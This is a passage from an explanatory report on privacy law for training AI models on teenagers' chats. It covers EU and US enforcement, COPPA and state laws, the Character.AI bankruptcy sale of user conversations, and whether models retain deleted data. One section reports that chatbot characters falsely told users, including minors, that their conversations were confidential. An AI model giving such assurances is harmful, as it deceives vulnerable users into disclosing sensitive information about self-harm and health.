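OpenAI challenged the Garante's decision in court, and on 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled all of it. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU office normally leads cases that affect several countries. OpenAI had no EU office when the bug occurred, but it had set one up in Ireland by the time the Garante decided the case.

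ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) observes that this procedural defeat is in practice a defeat on the merits. The court annulled the fine, but nobody can cite its judgment as proof that the training was lawful. The Garante can appeal only to the Court of Cassation, and only on points of law. It is unclear whether it has done so.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the enforcement record in its title as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count does not seem to include Italy's €5 million fine over the companion chatbot Replika, reported in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, criticized Replika's age checks, among other things. In early 2025 the Garante also restricted how the two Chinese companies behind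 DeepSeek could use Italians' data, according to its annual report (Garante Privacy, 2026).

Other cases ended in agreements. Ireland's regulator took X to court in 2024 for training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts, and dropped the case after X agreed not to use posts it had collected between May and August that year. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) closed its investigation of Snap's My AI chatbot in May 2024, after Snap reassessed the risks to users, including teenagers. None of these cases settled whether a company may train on health disclosures in private chats.

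### Whose consent counts for a child under 13?

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to other services that know a particular user is under 13. These services need verifiable parental consent, which means they must use a reliable method to check that the person agreeing is the parent. The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most changes.

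Under the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), a company must ask a parent for separate consent before it discloses a child's information "to third parties" to train or develop AI. The FTC explains in its commentary, not in the rule itself, that it considers such disclosures "not integral" to a service. Lawyers often summarize the change as a consent requirement for AI training. Akin's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025) leaves out the words "to third parties", which makes the requirement sound much broader than it is.

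Suppose a company sells a talking bear that sends a child's words to an AI developer and plays back the answers. The transfer is integral because the bear can't answer without it. If the developer also wants to train on the child's words, the toy company must ask the parent separately. If the parent refuses, the company must still let the child use the bear.

The FTC's commentary does not set the same condition for a company that trains its own model on the chats it collects. The company still needs a parent's consent before it uses a child's information for any purpose, and it must explain how it intends to use that information. But one consent could cover both the chatbot and the training. The FTC accepts that a company may have several purposes, such as improving its service, if its notice lists them. A parent can later refuse further use, but the company may then be allowed to end the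 child's access.

De-identification might remove the need for separate consent. The rule defines disclosure as releasing personal information "in identifiable form", so a company that removed identifiers before passing on the chats could argue that it had not disclosed personal information. It would have to be confident that no name or school remained in the text.

The amended rule also bans companies from keeping children's information indefinitely and requires them to publish a schedule for deleting it. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) notes that the FTC did not explain how this applies to data already used in training, or what a company must do if a parent later withdraws consent. In a 2022 FTC case, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data its weight-loss app Kurbo had collected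 from children without proper parental consent.

COPPA violations can be expensive. In August 2026, TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle claims that it had illegally collected information from children under 13 (Law360, *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*). However, a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't know a user is 12 may have no duties under COPPA.

### Who decides between 13 and 17?

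COPPA doesn't cover the girl because she is 15, and no federal law gives her or her parents a similar right to consent. New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, comes closest to providing one. It protects users under 18 if a service knows they are minors or is aimed mainly at minors. A company may process the personal data of users aged 13 to 17 only if strictly necessary for certain purposes or if the teenager herself gives informed consent.

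Those purposes include a company's internal operations, but the Act excludes research and development. Training a new model seems to count as research and development, so a company in New York would probably need the girl's consent. It would have to ask her separately from any other agreement and make refusal the most prominent option, which is almost the opposite of having training on by default.

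California gives teenagers a narrower right. A business that knows a consumer is under 16 needs permission before it sells her data or shares it for targeted advertising. She can give permission herself if she is at least 13; otherwise a parent must give it. A company doesn't need this permission to train its own model on her data, because that involves neither selling the data nor sharing it for advertising. Since January 2026, California has also treated all personal information about consumers a business knows are under 16 as sensitive, but the exception for improving a service still applies.

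Mills lists newer state laws on companion chatbots in California, New York and Connecticut, and notes that California's lets individuals sue. These laws mainly address safety, for example by requiring services to respond appropriately to users who mention suicide, and they do little to limit training. States can also use their general laws against deception. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing safety testing.

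The GDPR sets the age of digital consent at 16 and lets each country lower it to as little as 13. Below that age, a parent must consent for the child, but only if the company relies on consent as its legal basis for using the data. If the company relies on legitimate interest, it asks neither the child nor the parent, although the child's age should count in her favor when the company weighs its interests against hers. Article 88bis could therefore make the age limit irrelevant to much AI training, except where the company still needs explicit consent to use health data.

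### The girl's message in three places

The table shows how these rules would apply if the girl sent her message to a general-purpose chatbot and the company that runs it wanted to train its own model on the message.

| Question | California | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the message count as sensitive? | Yes, under the CCPA | Yes, as health data | Yes, as health data |
| Can the company train without consent? | Probably | No, on a strict reading | No, on a strict reading |
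| If the company relies on consent, who gives it? | No specific rule for training at 15 | A parent, because she is under 16 | The girl, because she is at least 13 |
| Who enforces the rules? | State attorney general and privacy agency | Usually Ireland's regulator, if the company's main EU office is there | ICO |

Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so its law resembles Germany's. It also has a Children's Code for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Under the code, these services should leave optional uses of a child's data off until the child turns them on. A chatbot can answer a child's message without training on it, so training looks like an optional use. The code is not a law in itself, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the courts must take it into account.

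In Germany, the girl's parents might learn about her self-harm when the company asks them for consent. The GDPR's preamble addresses this problem by stating that counseling services offered directly to children should not need a parent's permission. But a general-purpose chatbot may not count as a counseling service, and training a model on her message isn't counseling. If she complained about OpenAI to a German authority, that authority would normally have to let Ireland's regulator lead the case.

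## The Character.AI bankruptcy and models trained on minors' chats

Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It then put its app, its AI models and its users' conversations up for sale. Some of those users were children who had told its characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The case is an example of what can happen to a user's consent when the company that obtained it runs out of money, though one bankruptcy isn't enough to establish how buyers usually treat chats.

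### What was for sale

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, including some that posed as therapists or doctors. About 12 million people used it each month, for an average of two hours a day, according to a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). Kentucky's attorney general, who is suing the company, cites company records showing more than 21.6 million US accounts (figure reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

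About 2.1 million of these accounts belong to people who said they were under 18, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026). The real number of minors is probably higher. *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, notes that the state's complaint alleges the service had no meaningful way to check ages. In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, so most chats from known minors must predate that change.

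According to *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026), Character.AI links each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if it has flagged the user. Whoever owns this database could usually identify who wrote a chat.

Some of the characters also told users that nobody else would see what they wrote. In tests by the Consumer Federation of America, one replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard* that in another of the federation's tests, all five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters told a researcher that the conversation was confidential. A model generated these replies, and they were not company policy, but a 15-year-old who read one would have had little reason to look up the policy.

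### An argument over one clause

A bankrupt US company can sell its assets with a judge's approval. Under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, personal information gets extra protection only if the company's privacy policy, on the day it filed for bankruptcy, prohibited passing that information to unrelated companies. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that a sale that breaks such a policy requires a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who tells the judge what consumers would lose and how to limit the loss. The rule favors companies that promised their users little. The Code's definition of personal information also centers on contact details such as names and phone numbers, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers chats.

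Character.AI's policy stated that the company "may disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets. The company argued that this permitted the transfer and that it didn't need an ombudsman, although it was willing to accept one "under appropriate circumstances." The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, objected on 27 October, calling the clause ambiguous because it mentioned disclosing data but not selling it. The Trustee also pointed out that the company had updated its policy on 1 July while "actively seeking to sell its assets", as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia adopted the Trustee's objection in full.

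A version of the policy from August 2025 already contained a clause with the same key words, so the timing of the update is less suspicious than it looks. The company's reading of the clause is also the more natural one, since it is hard to see what else "disclose" would mean at the closing of a sale. But the same policy told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Few teenagers would take that to allow a transfer of their data in a bankruptcy, though a lawyer might reconcile the two statements. California's privacy law, for example, does not treat such a transfer as a sale if the buyer takes over the business and follows the law's other rules.

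At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. In November he ordered the appointment, and the Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. In *Keeping Kids Safe*, a release from Oregon's Department of Justice, Nguyen (2026) describes Thomson's task as reviewing any proposed sale of accounts, chats or "AI-related assets". That wording could cover the models as well as the database. An ombudsman only advises the judge, who makes the decision.

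### From a $10 million bid to a $32 million one

Disney had already offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's technology, excluding the app and users' conversations. On 14 November, the company announced an opening bid of $10 million for the app and conversations from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a business registered in Delaware the day before. The sale contract named no parent company or investors.

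Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Shannon accepted the bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, and that the company identified Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the bidder, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

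In October, 40 attorneys general set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard sale contract included none of them. In late November, a larger group of 42 attorneys general asked the judge to reject the proposed terms. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could resell the chats without telling anyone. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

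The company scheduled the auction for 1 December. The next day it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid worth over $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In its announcement, the company also gave the states part of what they had asked for.

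| Asset | Who would get it |
|---|---|
| App, website, brand and AI models | Smirks and Pangs |
| Other users' accounts and chat histories | Smirks and Pangs |
| Accounts of users under 18, and the associated data | Neither buyer |
| License to some of the technology | Disney |

The judge will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December and could approve them, reject them or add conditions. The company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

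Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says the information goes with the platform so that people can keep their characters and old conversations. This is a fair point, because many adults would be upset to lose them, and a buyer that runs the service needs the accounts.

Leaving out minors' data is a real concession, but it has gaps. It can protect only users the company knows are minors, so the database that changes hands would probably include the chats of a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20. The announcement also leaves unclear how the company treats users who have since turned 18. Someone who confided in a character at 15 may now have an adult's account that still contains the chats she wrote as a child. It is also unclear whether the company will delete the data it holds back, which matters because a bankrupt company with few staff is poorly placed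 to keep two million children's conversations safe.

### Whether the buyer has to keep the seller's promises

Privacy lawyers disagree about how much a user's agreement with Character.AI binds a new owner. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that the buyer would be bound by the old policy but could change its practices if users consented, perhaps in return for an incentive. The states read the proposed contract as imposing no such duty. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", according to EPIC's *AI Weekly*.

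Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). This standard language protects a buyer from the seller's old debts. One of the states' fears is that a buyer could also use the sale to escape the seller's promises about data.

The closest precedent suggests that Schroeder's description is overstated. The DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025 with about 13 million customers, as the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri recorded in *In re 23andMe Holding Co*. Its privacy policy, too, had said that data might be transferred in a sale. According to Midpage's summary of the opinion, the ombudsman recommended asking customers to opt in, and several states objected. The judge allowed the sale after the buyer, a nonprofit founded by one of 23andMe's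 founders, agreed to keep the privacy policy and add some protections. He also held that section 363 does not broadly override state law.

A buyer in bankruptcy must still obey privacy statutes, and a judge can accept a sale partly because the buyer has promised to keep the old policy. Smirks and Pangs says it is committed to Character.AI's privacy standards. But a promise in a press release is much weaker than one in a court order, because a later owner could ignore the press release.

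Neither sale depended on asking users for consent again. A girl who opened a Character.AI account at 15 agreed to a policy that mentioned a possible sale, but the eventual buyer did not exist yet. Even if she understood the clause, she couldn't have considered who the new owner would be or why it would want her chats. Saubestre thinks users should have to opt in before their data goes to the buyer. The buyer could easily do this by asking people when they next log in and deleting the chats of those who refuse or never return. But this would make the purchase less valuable, which is presumably why sellers don't offer it.

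### Kentucky's allegation about training

Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale does not change models already trained on them. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI failed to get the verifiable parental consent that US children's privacy law requires for children under 13, used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this use. Jones (2026) describes the complaint in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, an opinion article that argues for delaying the sale. No court has ruled on the allegations.

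The company's statement on training data confirms a small part of it. According to Jones, the company acknowledges there that it trains its models on users' interactions and that the data it processes and filters may contain personal information. The statement doesn't establish that the company trained on the chats of children under 13, or that it hid anything. The company told the court that users in Britain and the EU can opt out of training, but Americans cannot. If that is correct, a 15-year-old in Kentucky had fewer options on Character.AI than on ChatGPT.

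Parents had made similar accusations before. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that companies were collecting children's "most private thoughts to further train their models". Her lawsuit ended in a settlement in October 2026. Jones points out that the settlement did not establish whether the company trained on her son's chats.

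According to the states' filings, Character.AI told the proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. Someone with access to those records could probably find out whether a child's chats were in the training data. The records would be much better evidence than any extraction test, because a complete record would show this directly.

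### Whether a model still holds a deleted chat

If the records show that minors' chats were used, and the company then deletes the chats, the next question is whether anything of them remains in the models. European regulators have a test for this. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board considered when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, which would put the model itself outside the GDPR. Two probabilities both have to be insignificant:

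- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- that queries to the model would bring out such data, whether or not the user intended it

A regulator has to consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These depend on what else the person knows, what the attempt would cost and what technology exists. The regulator decides case by case. A company that claims its model is anonymous needs documents to support this, such as the results of membership inference and regurgitation tests.

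In the Board's view, if a model is truly anonymous, unlawful training does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful. If the model is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to it as well as to the chats, and a company that takes it over should check how the previous owner trained it. The Board also mentions deleting a model as a possible remedy. A Delaware judge doesn't have to follow the Board's view, but Character.AI has users around the world, and European regulators could apply the test to a new owner.

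In a February 2026 brief, the International Center for Law and Economics, a US research organization, argues instead that models are not databases and that the law should address what they disclose. On that view, there is little for the law to correct if a model has learned from a girl's message but never reveals anything about her.

The argument is correct that a model, unlike a database, can't reliably return a person's record when someone looks her up. The Hubble models retained almost nothing of biographies inserted once into their training data, and a patient's acquaintance could learn almost nothing from the medical model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested.

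But the same medical model did work somewhat like a database for someone who had a patient's appointment reminder. Barbero and colleagues also recovered examples from post-training, where companies mostly use chats. The Board's test takes account of what the person asking already knows, so it fits the evidence better than a general rule that models are or are not databases.

Its weak point is that it sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". A regulator who looked only at average results could call a model anonymous even if it badly exposed a few people.

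No one has published a test of whether minors' chats can be extracted from Character.AI's models, so we can only guess how much the models would reveal. One child's conversations are mixed in with millions of other users' chats, which should make them harder to extract. But people who spend two hours a day with a character probably return to the same troubles many times, and that repetition could make those details easier to extract.

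The sale would also give the buyer control that ordinary users don't have over the formatting that the attack by Barbero and colleagues depends on. This hardly matters for adults' chats, because the buyer would have the originals. But the models would be the buyer's only source for traces of what was written by minors whose accounts are not transferred. A buyer that wants to run an app has no obvious reason to look for these traces, but a later owner might.

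A law that addressed only disclosures would leave most of them unpunished, because they would go unrecognized. It also would not cover the use of the data, which is the main subject of Kentucky's complaint. If a company trained on a 12-year-old's account of her self-harm without asking her parents, it broke the rule on consent even if the model never repeats any of it.

### Orders to destroy models

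US regulators have sometimes made companies destroy models and algorithms built with unlawfully used data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, required the company to destroy models and algorithms developed with biometric information from users' photos. The 2022 order over WW International's Kurbo app required the destruction of those built with personal information from children under 13.

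The purpose of both orders was to stop the companies from keeping the benefit of data they should not have used. Neither order depended on proof that an algorithm could reproduce a child's weight or someone's face. The American remedy differs most from the European test on this point, since a model that had memorized nothing might fall outside the GDPR but could still be subject to an order like Kurbo's.

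The states cited these cases in their November objection and, according to Jones, asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on them from the sale. The Consumer Federation of America had made a similar point in a letter to the judge, which stated that users' chats are built into the company's models. The models' abilities probably did come from the chats, but claiming that the models memorized them would go beyond the evidence.

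Such an order would be much harder to apply to a large general model. The FTC's orders covered any model developed even partly with the data. That is reasonable for a face recognition system trained on an app's photos, because the system depends on those photos. But a large language model learns mostly from other text, and the same wording could require deleting the whole model because of a single 12-year-old's conversation. If the rule instead applied only when children's data made up a large share of the training set, a company could avoid it by adding more data from other people.

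Another difficulty is that what a model learned can be copied. Disney's license excludes users' conversations, but if the licensed technology includes models trained on them, Disney would have its own copy of whatever those models learned. A company may also have used one model's answers to train the next, and it is unclear how many of these later models an order should cover.

The bankruptcy judge faces a problem that the FTC did not. Everalbum and WW International agreed to their orders and bore the cost themselves. Character.AI is insolvent, so if the judge excluded its models from the sale, most of the cost would fall on its creditors, who did nothing to the children. He is also deciding whether to approve a sale, not whether the company broke privacy law. Kentucky's case on that question is unfinished, so he could reasonably be reluctant to reduce the sale price by a large amount because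 of an allegation.

If the company used chats only in post-training, the new owner could go back to the version of each model from before that stage and repeat the later training without the minors' chats. This would cost far less than destroying everything and starting again, and it would be more dependable than unlearning. The company's records should show which models need this. It wouldn't work for a model that had the chats in its pre-training data.

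Until someone has checked the records, the judge could at least bar the buyer from publishing or reselling the models' parameters. The buyer could then still retrain or withdraw the models if Kentucky turns out to be right.
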